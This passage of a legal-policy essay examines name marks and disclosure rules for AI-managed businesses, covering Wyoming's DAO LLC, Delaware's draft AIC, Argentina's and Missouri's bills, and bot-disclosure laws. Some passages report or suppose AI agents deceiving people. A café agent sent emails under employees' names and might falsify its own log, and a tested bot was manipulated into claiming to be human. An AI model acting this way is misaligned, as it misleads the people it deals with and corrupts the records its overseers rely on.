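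The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* (2021) required the registered name to include "DAO", "LAO" (for "limited liability autonomous organization") or "DAO LLC". The filer chooses the designation from a drop-down list and pays $100. According to the Wyoming Secretary of State's guide for applicants, *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO)* (2021), "DAO" alone is not enough, because the general LLC law also requires "LLC" or one of its variants.

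The company's articles of organization (the founding document it files with the state) or its operating agreement must also include a conspicuous notice that members' rights may differ materially from those in other LLCs. The company may reduce or eliminate fiduciary duties (duties to act loyally and carefully on someone else's behalf) and may restrict members from leaving or getting their money back. The notice is useful to someone thinking of investing, but a flour supplier was never owed those duties, so she learns almost nothing from it about whether the company will pay her.

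The statute dealt with machine management separately, and the legislature soon rewrote that part. In the 2021 text, the articles could define the company as either "member managed" or "algorithmically managed", and the law presumed a company was member managed if it did not choose. Choosing "algorithmically managed" normally gave management to the smart contract, which the state allowed only if someone could update the code. The amended text, printed in the Wyoming Statutes as *Definition and Election of Decentralized Autonomous Organization Status* (2022), keeps the name rule and the notice but drops the choice between the two labels. The articles must now explain how the members will manage the company, "including to what extent the management will be conducted algorithmically".

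The change replaced an optional label with a compulsory description of how far code runs the company, which suits businesses where people and machines share the decisions. But the description appears in the company's articles, not in its name. A company whose members vote on everything and one that leaves nearly everything to code can both be called "DAO LLC", so a supplier has to find the filing to learn which kind she is dealing with.

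Even so, she would learn less from the filing about an AI agent than about a smart contract. Wyoming's 2021 text required the articles to give a public identifier for any smart contract that directly runs the company. A programmer can use the identifier to find the code and work out beforehand what will happen when, for example, a vote passes. But no one could have worked out from the instructions given to Luna, the agent at the San Francisco gift shop, which applicants it would turn down.

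A year after the law took effect, few organisations had adopted the form. Kramer Levin counted registrations in July 2022 and found Wyoming ahead of Vermont and Tennessee, which had comparable laws. Tennessee had fewer than five, and none of the best-known DAOs had registered in Wyoming. The firm put the number of active DAOs at nearly 5,000, together holding $9.7 billion, but could not tell how many of the registered companies were active. In 2024 Wyoming's legislators tried again with a separate legal form, the DUNA, which the investment firm a16z crypto supported (Fortune, 2024).

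These counts cover only registrations, so they cannot show whether a bank or supplier treats "Betty's Plumbing DAO LLC" differently from "Betty's Plumbing LLC". So few of these companies exist that most suppliers have probably never seen "DAO" on an invoice and would have to look it up before they could react.

### What happened when firms added ".com"

The evidence on how investors respond to names is better. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied companies that announced a change to an internet-related dotcom name. They used an event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with its normal return. If a share rises 6% on a day when it would normally have risen 1%, the abnormal return is 5 percentage points. Over the ten days around the announcement, the abnormal returns added up to about 74%, and the gain did not fade afterwards.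 It was similar for all the firms, regardless of how much they had to do with the internet.

Lee (2001), in *What's in a name.com*, also found that share prices and trading rose when firms added ".com" to their names, but that prices rose more when firms supported the name with other strategic investments. The two studies differ on how much the substance behind the name mattered. The effect may also have been specific to the dotcom period. Mase (2009), in *The impact of name changes on company value*, notes that earlier American research had found little effect from changing a name, except in a small sample of dotcom companies.

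Mutual fund investors behaved similarly. Cooper, Rau and Huseyin Gulen studied funds that changed their names to match an investment style then in fashion. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Mutual Fund Name Change May Equal Gain*, these funds took in new money equal to 30% of their size in the following year, well above the figure for funds that took unfashionable names. The inflow did not depend on the funds' performance. Rau's explanation, on his page *Name Changes*, is that in hot markets investors buy firms with "even a vague connection to the hot industry".

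The investors in these studies were responding to a publicised change, in a name that the company had chosen to attract them, and they could sell the shares if they were wrong. A miller deciding whether to give thirty days' credit would be reading a compulsory suffix on an order form, possibly for the fiftieth time, and could not sell a bad debt so easily. The studies therefore give little reason to think that she would notice the mark.

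They do suggest what could happen if she noticed. Cooper and colleagues found that a label moved prices by the same amount whether or not the business matched it. A mark for AI management could likewise bring the same machine penalty to every company that carried it. If AI were in fashion, the mark could instead bring a premium, and companies run by people would want it too. The registrar would have to stop them, as British registrars stop unlimited companies from calling themselves "Limited". A registrar can check a company's liability in the registry's files, but would have to investigate the business to find out who makes its decisions.

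### Companies that the mark would miss or misdescribe

Most customers never see a company's registered name. The British advice service Business Gateway, in *Naming your limited company or limited liability partnership*, gives the examples of Ben & Jerry's Homemade Ltd, which trades as Ben & Jerry's, and Nairn's Oatcakes Ltd, which trades as Nairn's. Someone who buys a coffee at Andon Café would have no reason to think about Vectorview AB, with or without a mark. The miller is more likely to see the mark, since the registered name should be on the bakery's paperwork. A job applicant may see only the trading name on an advert until she receives a contract, after the agent has already interviewed her. A legislature could also require the mark beside the trading name on shop signs and job adverts, much as the Victorians required companies to paint their names on their premises. That would reach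 more people, but many of them would have nothing at stake.

A company can also hand control to AI long after it registers, as the three businesses that Skyfall AI bought did. In Wyoming, an existing LLC can become a DAO by amending its articles, and the 2021 text of the law required a company to amend them again whenever it updated its smart contracts. Under a similar rule for AI agents, an owner would have to file a new name and then change the bank account, invoices and sign, and change everything back if they switched the agent off. An owner who ignored the rule would probably get away with it, because the company's legal existence doesn't depend on the filing and an agent can start work without anyone telling the registrar.

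Some businesses use AI in only one department. A name has room for a word or two, so the law would need a threshold for requiring the mark, and the result would depend on what it measured. Suppose a bakery's agent places 400 orders of £50 in a year, and a director signs one lease for £60,000. The agent made more than 99% of the decisions but committed only a quarter of the money. The bakery would count as AI-run under a rule based on the number of decisions, but not under one based on value. Under either rule, the miller still wouldn't know whether an agent buys the flour, and a job applicant wouldn't know whether an agent does the hiring.

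The largest gap is probably companies that never elect the status. Garrett Sutton, a lawyer whose firm sets up companies, writes in *The Wyoming DAO LLC* that his firm has never formed one. His clients prefer to keep their governance confidential, and anyone can read smart contracts on a blockchain. An ordinary LLC gives them limited liability without the mark or the publicity. English owners in 1855 could get limited liability only by accepting a mark, so even reluctant owners had a reason to carry it.

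An AI-run bakery is in the same position as Sutton's clients. It can register as an ordinary company and let an agent do the buying, so a voluntary mark would attract mainly businesses that want to advertise that they are run by AI. The proposals in Delaware and Argentina for company forms designed for AI management will face the same problem unless the new form offers something an ordinary company cannot get.

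A legislature could instead make the mark compulsory for any company that meets a definition, whatever legal form it chose. It could even require every business to state in its name how it is managed, so that a missing mark would be a breach rather than ambiguous. German names come close to this for liability, since a registered sole trader has to add "e.K." just as a limited company adds "GmbH", according to IHK Frankfurt's *Company name law*. But every human-run business would have to change its name because a few use agents, and the registrar would still have to take each owner's word for it.

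### A mark in the register, or for the regulator alone

Some of these problems are smaller if the mark is a line in the public register instead of part of the company's name. The owner can update the entry without reprinting anything, specify that an agent does the buying and a person does the hiring, and add a date so that a supplier can see when the arrangement changed. Wyoming's amended statement on algorithmic management already works roughly like this, but it is a passage in a legal document rather than a standard field that credit-checking software could read.

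The drawback is that people who give credit, as Lord Watson acknowledged, do not check the register, or check it only when a bill is overdue. A search is now quicker than a trip to a Victorian registry, and a bank about to lend £50,000 will probably make one. A miller filling a £200 order probably won't, and a customer buying a loaf certainly won't.

A register entry could even leave the miller worse off. In Salomon's case the creditors lost partly because the law had given them a way to find out, and the judges held them responsible for not using it. If courts treated an entry about AI management the same way, a bakery could answer her complaint by pointing to an entry she had never read. To avoid this, a legislature would have to provide that the entry does not count as notice to small suppliers and consumers, or that it never excuses a misleading statement made to them directly.

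The EU's rules for financial markets require a mark that the other side of the deal does not see. Since January 2018, investment firms that report their trades to a national regulator have had to identify the person or computer algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision, and the one responsible for carrying it out. They give a personal identifier for a person and a firm-assigned code for an algorithm. If both were involved in carrying out the trade, the firm decides which was primarily responsible, using criteria it has set in advance. Because each report covers a single trade, the firm never has to describe its whole business as algorithmic or human. If it hands a desk over to an algorithm partway through the day, it reports different codes from then on.

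An identifier of this kind is useful after the fact, when a regulator wants to trace a run of strange orders to a single program. The records could also reveal one AI model's mistake repeated across many bakeries, if the codes identified the model and not just each bakery's copy of it. The identifier cannot help a counterparty negotiate or expose the firm to a machine penalty. Investment firms already had to report their trades to a regulator, so the EU only had to add some fields to an existing form, but bakeries don't report their flour orders to any authority.

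## Company forms designed for AI management

An owner who lets an AI agent do the buying has little reason to disclose this in the company's name without getting something useful in return. Officials in Delaware and the government of Argentina have each drafted a new type of company for AI management, which would give owners a settled legal position in exchange for certain duties. Legislators in Missouri have instead proposed banning AI managers. Each plan would affect what counterparties learn before a deal and whom they can pursue if it goes wrong.

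Suppose a shop that sells office supplies to other firms emails a Pennsylvania wholesaler it has never dealt with. The shop orders $8,000 of paper and printer toner and asks for thirty days to pay. An AI agent manages the shop, and it chose the toner and wrote the email. The wholesaler, whose own business is a small company, has to decide whether to ship.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

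Delaware is the legal home of nearly 2.3 million businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026). In July 2025 Governor Matt Meyer signed a resolution to develop an AI "sandbox" (Delaware Governor's Office, *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*, 2025). A sandbox is a supervised trial in which a state relaxes some of its rules for the firms it admits. The resulting draft bill, dated 2 June 2026, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC (Delaware General Assembly, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, 2026).

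The bill is still a draft. Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly. Lawmakers will probably consider it when they return in January, according to WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*. It would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

An AI agent would be the company's manager and conduct its business "without routine human supervision or intervention". The company would have exactly one owner, called the member in the draft. The owner would choose the agent. If the agent stopped working, the owner would have to appoint another within 30 days and run the business until then. During the trial, the owner would have to be a Delaware entity such as a corporation or an LLC, so there would be two companies between the business and the person who ultimately profits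 from it.

A committee chaired by the Secretary of State would decide which applicants to admit to the sandbox. Its voting members would include the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court. The committee could exempt a company from particular regulations but not from criminal or consumer protection law. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the sandbox would close after 30 months. An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking.

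### What the wholesaler would learn

The shop's name would have to include "Artificial Intelligence Company", "A.I.C." or "AIC". Such a name is more informative than Wyoming's "DAO LLC", which can describe a company that people run entirely by vote. The public certificate that creates the company must state that an AI agent manages it, name the owner and describe the company's purpose in reasonable detail.

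The draft also requires a notice to each counterparty before the company interacts with it. The wholesaler would have to receive:

- the name and contact details of the firm that owns the shop, and its registration number;
- a statement that the state has authorised the test but does not endorse it, and that a liability shield applies;
- the exact date on which the test should end, with a warning that it may end sooner;
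- contact details for complaints to the sandbox's administrator or, over a breach of the law or a consumer matter, to the Attorney General;
- a warning that, by going ahead, she accepts Delaware's courts and agrees to take any dispute only to its Court of Chancery, which specialises in business cases.

The end date may be the most useful item, because if the test finishes in three weeks and the bill falls due in thirty days, she can ask for cash. The draft requires the owner to meet any obligations that continue after the test or find someone else to do so, but she would still be collecting from a closing business.

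The list does not include a plain statement that an AI agent manages the company. The notice must state that "the innovation is authorized under this chapter", but a reader has to look up the chapter to learn that "innovation" means using an AI agent to conduct business in a novel way. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, who founded the AI compliance firm Norm Ai, nevertheless assure readers that counterparties will know they are dealing with an autonomous entity (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*). The wholesaler would probably know this from the letters in the shop's name, not from the notice. The committee may require further disclosures, so it could easily add a sentence in plain English. It could also require the shop to disclose how much cash it holds, how much the agent may spend and whether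 anyone reviews the agent's orders, none of which is on the list.

The notice informs the wholesaler, but its clause about courts also reduces her recourse if she ships. Without the clause, she could probably bring an $8,000 claim near home. Under the draft, she would have to bring it in Delaware, which might cost more than she could recover.

The administrator could suspend or dissolve a shop that skipped the notice. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the liability shield is only for participants that follow the rules, but the draft's section on the owner's liability does not make the shield depend on giving notice. If it did, owners would have a much stronger reason to check that their agent sends the notice every time.

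The draft defines a counterparty as an entity that transacts with the AIC, which excludes individuals. It also lets the company test its business only with counterparties. Taken literally, these provisions would stop an AIC from selling to the public, so a gift shop like Andon Market could not use the form. Yet the complaint route for consumer matters suggests that the drafters expected some consumers to be involved. If courts read the restriction loosely, a walk-in customer could deal with an AIC but would have no right to the notice. Neither would a job applicant, or a wholesaler who traded in her own name without forming a company, even though such people are the least able to investigate a business themselves.

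Those who do qualify also face a risk, because the draft treats every outsider as knowing everything in the company's public filings, much as the House of Lords treated Salomon's creditors. An AIC has power to act only within its stated purpose. Suppose the shop's certificate describes a business in paper and pens. If the toner turned out to be a bad purchase, the shop might argue that it had no power to order toner and that the wholesaler knew this. The draft does not settle what would happen to such a contract, so a careful supplier would have to read the certificate before shipping.

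The wholesaler would not have access to much of what the state learned. Applicants must tell the committee what risks counterparties will face, but the draft would exempt those descriptions, and other records the owner submits, from public records law. It similarly protects complaints and investigation results. If five suppliers had already complained that the shop paid late, the wholesaler probably could not find out from the state. The committee may publish interim results, but it does not have to publish any results until after the last test ends.

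### Funding and logs as substitutes for telling

A supplier who is sure of payment has less need to know who manages the business. The draft partly relies on this, since it requires the owner to keep the company "adequately capitalized". The company must be able to keep operating, have enough capital for what it does, and pay its debts as they fall due. Its assets must exceed its debts plus a minimum capital amount, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or securities it can quickly sell for cash. The draft gives no figure for the minimum, which the Secretary of State would set.

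Suppose she sets it at $25,000. The shop has $15,000 in cash and $35,000 of stock, and owes $30,000, including $8,000 to the wholesaler. Its assets total $50,000 but must exceed $55,000, which is its debts plus the $25,000. It is also $10,000 short of the required cash. The owner would have to pay in $10,000, which would fix both problems. If the owner refuses, a creditor can enforce the duty on the company's behalf. This right would be valuable to the wholesaler, since a supplier to an ordinary LLC usually cannot make its owner put in more money.

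The right may be even stronger than the drafters intended. If, after this payment, the agent bought $200,000 of toner on credit for a discontinued printer, and the shop could sell the toner for only $20,000, the company would have assets of $80,000 and debts of $230,000. An owner who chose Delaware for limited liability would then have to cover the agent's whole mistake, contributing a little over $175,000 to restore adequate capital.

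Under another clause, the owner is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the owner. A court would have to reconcile the two provisions. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, notes that Ann Lipton, who writes for the Business Law Prof Blog, has also questioned whether the form would provide the intended protection. Jenkins's own objection is that nobody should want to protect the owners of such a company.

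The wholesaler cannot rely on the generous reading. The owner is itself a company, so even an unlimited duty to contribute is worth only what that company has. Applicants must prove to the committee that they have enough capital, but the wholesaler would not see the proof. The draft also does not require an outside auditor to check the shop's balance afterwards. The owner or the agent may decide to pay money out to the owner, as long as enough capital remains. If the shop fails, the state's $1,000 annual tax is paid before her bill.

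Underfunding also weakens the owner's protection less than Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's summary suggests. They write that the owner is protected from the company's debts unless it fails to capitalise the company or uses it for fraud or a willful violation of law. Under the draft, an owner of an underfunded company loses a defence against two arguments, that the shop acted as the owner's agent and that the shop was merely the owner's instrument. The wholesaler would still have to win one of those arguments. Even if the company has plenty of money, the owner loses the protection by committing fraud, willfully breaking the law, or letting the shop do business that the owner knew, or should have known, was outside the shop's stated purpose.

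The draft does not create a compensation fund or require insurance. If a test fails early, the owner must report to the administrator on what it did to protect counterparties from harm. The draft does not let the administrator award them money, so a wholesaler with an unpaid bill would have to sue.

The activity log would help her mainly at that stage. The agent must log every action it takes in a signed record, and the owner must keep the business's records for at least two years after leaving the sandbox. The owner can read them and the administrator can inspect them. A counterparty has no such right, although a court could order the shop to produce the log in a lawsuit. The log might then show that the agent had ordered the toner when the account was already empty.

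The log's value as evidence depends on who keeps it. The draft has the agent document its own actions, and does not require a tamper-proof format or a copy held by someone else. Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, sent emails under two employees' names. An agent that does this could put the same false names in its log. Copies of the emails on an outside server would be better evidence, because the agent could not alter them.

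The draft does address the problem of proving what a machine intended. It presumes that an agent meant to do what it did and to cause any consequences that a prudent person would have foreseen. It also presumes that the agent and the company know whatever the agent stores or can work out from its training. A supplier who claimed that the shop had ordered goods it never meant to pay for would not have to identify a person who had that intention. These presumptions would help her whether or not she had received a notice. However, they would help mainly in a claim against the shop, and a shop with no assets could not pay the award.

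### Traceability and the people behind the plan

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that giving an autonomous system a legal form makes its conduct visible and traceable and creates "a defined target" for responsibility and damages. They expect a ban to fail, and warn that if the United States offers no legal form that holds such businesses accountable, the activity will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware committee that studied the issue, made a similar case on behalf of counterparties. He said that agents are already transacting and that no clear party is accountable when things go wrong, according to the local news site Spotlight Delaware.

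If the shop is an ordinary LLC, the wholesaler can already sue the LLC. Nay himself argued in 2023 that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. The AIC would add a recognisable name, an owner with a duty to fund it, a log and a local office. The office belongs to a registered agent, a firm that receives legal papers for companies. The firm must have a person there during business hours and must forward letters to both the company and a human representative of the owner. A supplier whose emails get no sensible reply could therefore reach a person by post.

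These benefits do not obviously require a new form. A legislature could require the same log and human contact of any company that lets an agent place orders. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said the idea "seems like a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability", WHYY reports. Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the state is trying to define who is liable, not to shield anyone. But the bill's principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to enter the sandbox is the chance to test an autonomous entity with a liability shield. Both descriptions can be accurate, since the draft places liability on the company and mostly keeps it off the owner. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the reasons offered do not justify so generous a shield, according to TechSpot's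 *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*.

Another criticism concerns who is promoting the plan. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the public case for it came from the official who would run the scheme and the founder of Norm Ai, the firm building it. Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership that is developing the framework for industry. Delaware's Department of State would not tell WHYY whether it pays the firm or what written agreements they have. The criticism applies better to the partnership than to the text of the bill, since Zeberkiewicz works for a law firm, not Norm Ai.

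The state's own financial interest may matter more to a counterparty. The Secretary of State would chair the committee, appoint two of its ten voting members and set the minimum capital. Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's AI Commission that a new entity form would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", according to Spotlight Delaware. Taxes and fees on companies already bring in more than $2 billion, about a third of the state's revenue. A high minimum would protect suppliers but discourage owners from registering, so the Secretary would have to weigh suppliers' safety against the state's income. In October, James Comer, chair of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, asked the governor for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal limits on such state initiatives.

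The AIC would probably attract few AI-managed shops. An ordinary LLC needs no notice, log, minimum capital or end date, so the AIC would appeal mainly to owners who need an exemption from some regulation, want the extra defence against agency-law claims, or like the publicity. If an order didn't have "AIC" on it, the wholesaler still couldn't tell whether AI managed the shop.

### Argentina's answerable human

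In May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to replace the general corporations law in force since 1972. The bill includes a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots could run without human shareholders. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), even the most autonomous version, a blockchain-based company modelled on a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), would still involve several people. A human promoter, who sets up the company, would have unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. A human legal representative would have to act whenever a person's signature is needed, and a human compliance officer would be required wherever anti-money-laundering rules apply.

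Under this approach, the office-supplies shop's creditors would look to a person, the promoter, for payment, rather than to a fund as in Delaware. Whether the wholesaler could collect $8,000 from the promoter depends on how courts read the words "at formation". On a narrow reading, the promoter might owe the first month's rent but not the price of toner the agent ordered a year later. Even on a broad reading, an owner who expected trouble could recruit a promoter with no assets. The wholesaler would do better to ask for a personal guarantee from someone whose finances she can check.

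A supplier might never come across the legal representative, because an emailed purchase order does not usually need a person's signature. A representative with the power to correct an order could still be useful, as one would have been to the customers who wanted mugs from Andon Market. The Next Web describes what these representatives must answer for but mentions no duty to tell suppliers that agents run the company.

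President Javier Milei defends the bill on much the same ground as Delaware's officials, arguing that a defined legal category gives regulators a named structure to deal with instead of unaccountable software. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that removing a clearly accountable human creates the kind of liability gap that company law is supposed to prevent. The provisions on the promoter partly close that gap for debts, but critics also point out that the threat of prosecution, which restrains human executives, has little effect on an algorithm. As of July, it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the bill.

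### What a ban does to disclosure

Missouri's *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act*, a House bill, would bar AI systems from serving as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity, and any such appointment would be void. AI systems could not own property. Any attempt to shift blame solely onto an AI system would also be void, and whoever directed or deployed the system would be responsible for harm. The bill does not require any disclosure to counterparties. A Senate version, *Creates provisions relating to artificial intelligence* (2026), went to committee in February.

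One advantage of the ban is that it would stop a business from naming an AI as its owner, as Andon Market's website did. Another is that a person would hold each post and the legal duties that go with it. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, takes a similar view of Argentina's plan and writes that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

But the ban can more easily stop an agent from holding a manager's title than from making a manager's decisions. The owner of the office-supplies shop could appoint his cousin as manager and leave the agent to choose stock, set prices and place orders, while the cousin signs perhaps one form a year. A court could hold that the agent was serving in a "similar role", but only if someone found out how the shop worked and brought a case. The bill also requires deployers to oversee any system that could affect people's property. But it accepts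 compliance with a recognised risk-management framework as proof of oversight, so a deployer could meet the requirement without anyone reviewing the agent's orders.

A ban on AI managers would leave the wholesaler knowing less than she would under a law that allowed them. In Delaware, a company carries the letters "AIC" only if an AI agent is formally its manager, so under a ban the letters would never appear. The paperwork would name a human manager, which is more misleading than naming no manager. Even an owner who wanted to be candid would have a reason to keep quiet, because writing "an AI agent manages this shop" on an invoice could amount to admitting a breach. A legislature that wanted both a ban and disclosure would have to base the disclosure requirement on what the agent does, such as placing orders without review, rather than on its title.

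The rule on responsibility might not get her paid either. A "deployer" under the House bill can be a corporation, so the party responsible for the agent's order may be the shop's own company, which already owed her the $8,000. The cousin would not normally owe the company's debts just because he manages it. The Senate version would also let courts hold a parent company accountable if an AI system causes significant harm. But one unpaid toner bill might not count as significant harm, and the clause would not help if the shop had no parent company.

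If the wholesaler asks who manages the shop, the owner can truthfully name his cousin, so she would learn more by asking whether a person reads each order.

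## Laws that require a bot to say it is a bot

If the wholesaler emails the shop to ask whether a person reads each order, the agent may write the reply. Unlike Delaware's draft, laws in four American states and the European Union are already in force, and they require a machine to identify itself in some conversations, which is called a bot disclosure. She would learn from this that a machine wrote the email, but not whether a machine runs the shop. She may not get even that, because some of the laws protect only consumers and the others have other gaps.

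### The five laws

The oldest of these laws is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), which took effect in July 2019. The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (2019) took effect on 19 July 2020, according to *New Jersey*, a guide by the law firm Orrick. Both define a bot as an "automated online account", which describes a fake social media profile better than an agent running a café.

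The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) and the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) deal mainly with consumer sales. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is the broadest of the five laws. Two weeks before that date, the European Commission explained how it interprets the article in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

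| Law | What triggers the duty | Who benefits | Must the business intend to deceive? | When and how it must disclose | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | A bot communicates online to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote | People and companies in California | Yes | Disclosure is a defence if clear and conspicuous | Attorney General; up to $2,500 per violation |
| New Jersey | An online bot communicates in connection with selling or advertising merchandise or real estate, or seeks political support | People and companies in New Jersey | No | At the outset, clearly and conspicuously | $2,500, then $5,000, then $10,000 per offence; Attorney General can seek an injunction |
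| Maine | Computer technology in trade may lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human | Consumers | No | Clear and conspicuous notice | Unfair Trade Practices Act |
| Utah | A consumer transaction, or a high-risk interaction in a licensed occupation | Consumers and clients of licensed professionals | No | When clearly asked; prominently and at the start if high-risk | Division of Consumer Protection; up to $2,500 per violation |
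| EU, Article 50(1) | An AI system interacts directly with a person, unless this is obvious | Anyone, including people acting for a firm | No | By the first interaction, clearly and distinguishably | National authorities and the EU's AI Office; up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

The two older laws have not changed. The legal database Counsel Stack still gives California's 2018 wording in *California § 17941* (2026) and New Jersey's original text in *New Jersey § 56:18-2* (2026). In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed parts of the AI Act, but not the duty to identify a bot. Within Article 50, it delayed only the requirement to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and only until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. A longer delay affects job applicants, because the regulation also moved the Act's rules on high-risk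 systems to 2 December 2027, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains.

### What the business must have intended

California's law is the hardest to break. A business violates it only if it intends to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity, and does so to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the message in order to encourage a purchase or sale or influence a vote. If a bakery's agent signs its emails "Anna, Purchasing" to order forty sacks of flour that the bakery really wants and pays for, the bakery has misled the miller about who wrote to her, but the order is genuine. A prosecutor could argue that the signature is part of the content, but would still have to prove the bakery's purpose.

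New Jersey's bill began with nearly the same words. A marked-up version from the New Jersey Legislature shows that legislators replaced the phrase about knowing deception with a plain requirement to disclose at the outset. Under the final law, the state has to show only that the bot's first message to the miller lacked a clear notice. The email would be good evidence of that, whereas evidence of intent may exist only in the agent's instructions, if at all.

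Maine requires a business to give notice if its chatbot, or "any other computer technology", may lead a reasonable consumer to think she is dealing with a human. A bot too crude to be mistaken for a human needs no notice, so the law will cover more businesses as their bots improve.

The two older laws also define a bot differently, which could matter for companies run by agents. California counts an account as a bot if its posts "are not the result of a person", and it defines "person" to include companies. An owner could therefore argue that the agent's posts are the result of a person, namely his company. A court would probably reject that argument, because it would leave the law with almost no bots to regulate. New Jersey's law avoids the problem because its test is whether a "live natural person" directly generated the posts.

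### Volunteering and answering

Utah mostly requires disclosure only when the customer asks. A business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose this if the customer makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to know whether she is dealing with a human. "Am I talking to a person?" would qualify, but "How long have you worked there, Anna?" probably would not, even though a customer would ask that only if she believed Anna was a person.

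Licensed professionals in Utah must disclose their use of AI in high-risk dealings without being asked. These dealings include collecting health, financial or biometric data, and giving personalised advice that someone might reasonably rely on to make a significant decision. They must do so aloud at the start of a spoken interaction and in writing before a written one. Running a bakery or gift shop is not a licensed occupation of this kind, so customers there have to ask whether they are dealing with AI.

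Programming a bot to disclose what it is at the start of a chat is generally easier than ensuring that it answers truthfully when asked, though for an honest person answering is the lighter duty. A programmer can fix a notice to the top of every chat, where it will appear whatever the model writes, but a truthful answer depends on how the model behaves in untested conversations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410*, a 2025 analysis of a bill to widen California's law, describes the opening notice as relatively simple to program. Keeping a bot from ever misrepresenting itself takes adversarial testing, which has historically been expensive and can still miss errors.

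The committee's example is a customer service bot from Bland AI. The magazine WIRED tested the bot in a mock call from a dermatology office. The bot had instructions to disclose that it was an AI, but it was easy to manipulate into claiming to be human.

Utah will not bring an enforcement action over a missing disclosure if the AI clearly identifies itself at the outset and throughout the interaction. An owner who does not trust his agent to answer honestly can therefore label every interaction as AI from start to finish.

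The EU requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI by the first interaction at the latest. The European Commission says the system must also disclose this whenever someone asks what it is, or when the exchange suggests that the person is likely to be confused. In Stockholm, the question about Anna's years of service should therefore be enough to require disclosure.

The Commission does not accept a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions, a vague word such as "assistant", or a general line like "Services on this website use AI". By the same reasoning, a sign reading "AI agents run this shop" would probably not satisfy Article 50, because a caller would not learn from it that the voice on the telephone is a machine.

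### Naming the agent's principal

The text of Article 50 requires only that people be informed that they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission interprets it to mean that an agent that might write to people, negotiate or conclude contracts should disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting, even when the person on the other side represents a company. The bakery's email to the miller might then begin "AI purchasing agent for Hill Street Bakery Ltd", so that she knows which business to invoice or, if necessary, sue.

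The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means. A software vendor could argue that the legislature never required disclosure of the principal's name. If the court agreed, the article would entitle people in the EU to know that Luna or Mona was a machine, but not which company it was acting for.

American and European legislators also put the duty on different parties. All four state laws apply to the business that uses the bot, while Article 50(1) applies to the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A bakery that rents an agent from a software vendor is only a "deployer", so the vendor must build the agent to identify itself no matter who uses it. The vendor has probably not done this if the agent will sign as Anna whenever an owner tells it to.

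A company that develops an agent in-house for its own use is also a provider, which is probably Andon Labs' position at the Stockholm café. On Pion, its platform for other people's businesses, the lab would presumably be the provider and each owner a deployer. Regulating providers means one vendor can correct thousands of businesses with a single update, but if a miller in the EU complains about a missing notice, her complaint concerns a software company she may never have heard of.

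### When a person delivers the message

All five laws regulate conversations, so an owner can avoid them by having a person handle the conversations. The Commission excludes cases where a customer service worker uses an AI tool to help her communicate, or where a person passes on what an AI produced. But the duty still applies if a human could step in but doesn't, and AI-written replies need a disclosure unless people have properly reviewed them and sent them as the main correspondents. A one-click approval probably does not count as proper review, but a regulator would have to find out how the employee works. Utah's law has a similar limit, since it defines generative AI as operating "with limited or no human oversight".

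Bot disclosure is therefore a poor guide to whether an AI manages the business. The EU requires disclosure for a chatbot even when it recites rules set by human managers, but that requirement doesn't cover a human barista who charges a price set by an AI.

Article 50 also excludes exchanges between AI systems if their output is not meant to reach a person. If the wholesaler used her own agent to process orders, and no person was meant to see them, the shop's agent would not have to identify itself.

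Suppliers have less protection than customers. Maine's law covers only consumers. Utah's duty to answer truthfully when asked whether someone is dealing with a machine briefly covered dealings between businesses and with employees, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, but in 2025 the state narrowed it to consumer transactions.

### An AI interviews a job applicant

Suppose an AI agent phones an applicant for a shop job, as Luna did in San Francisco. California's law probably does not apply, because a phone call does not come from an online account and a job offer is not an ordinary purchase or sale. A lawyer could describe hiring as buying a service, but would still have to prove that the shop meant to deceive the applicant about the content of the call. New Jersey's law covers merchandise, real estate and elections, and Maine's and Utah's laws concern consumers. So these laws generally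 give an American applicant no right to learn that her interviewer is a machine, even if she asks.

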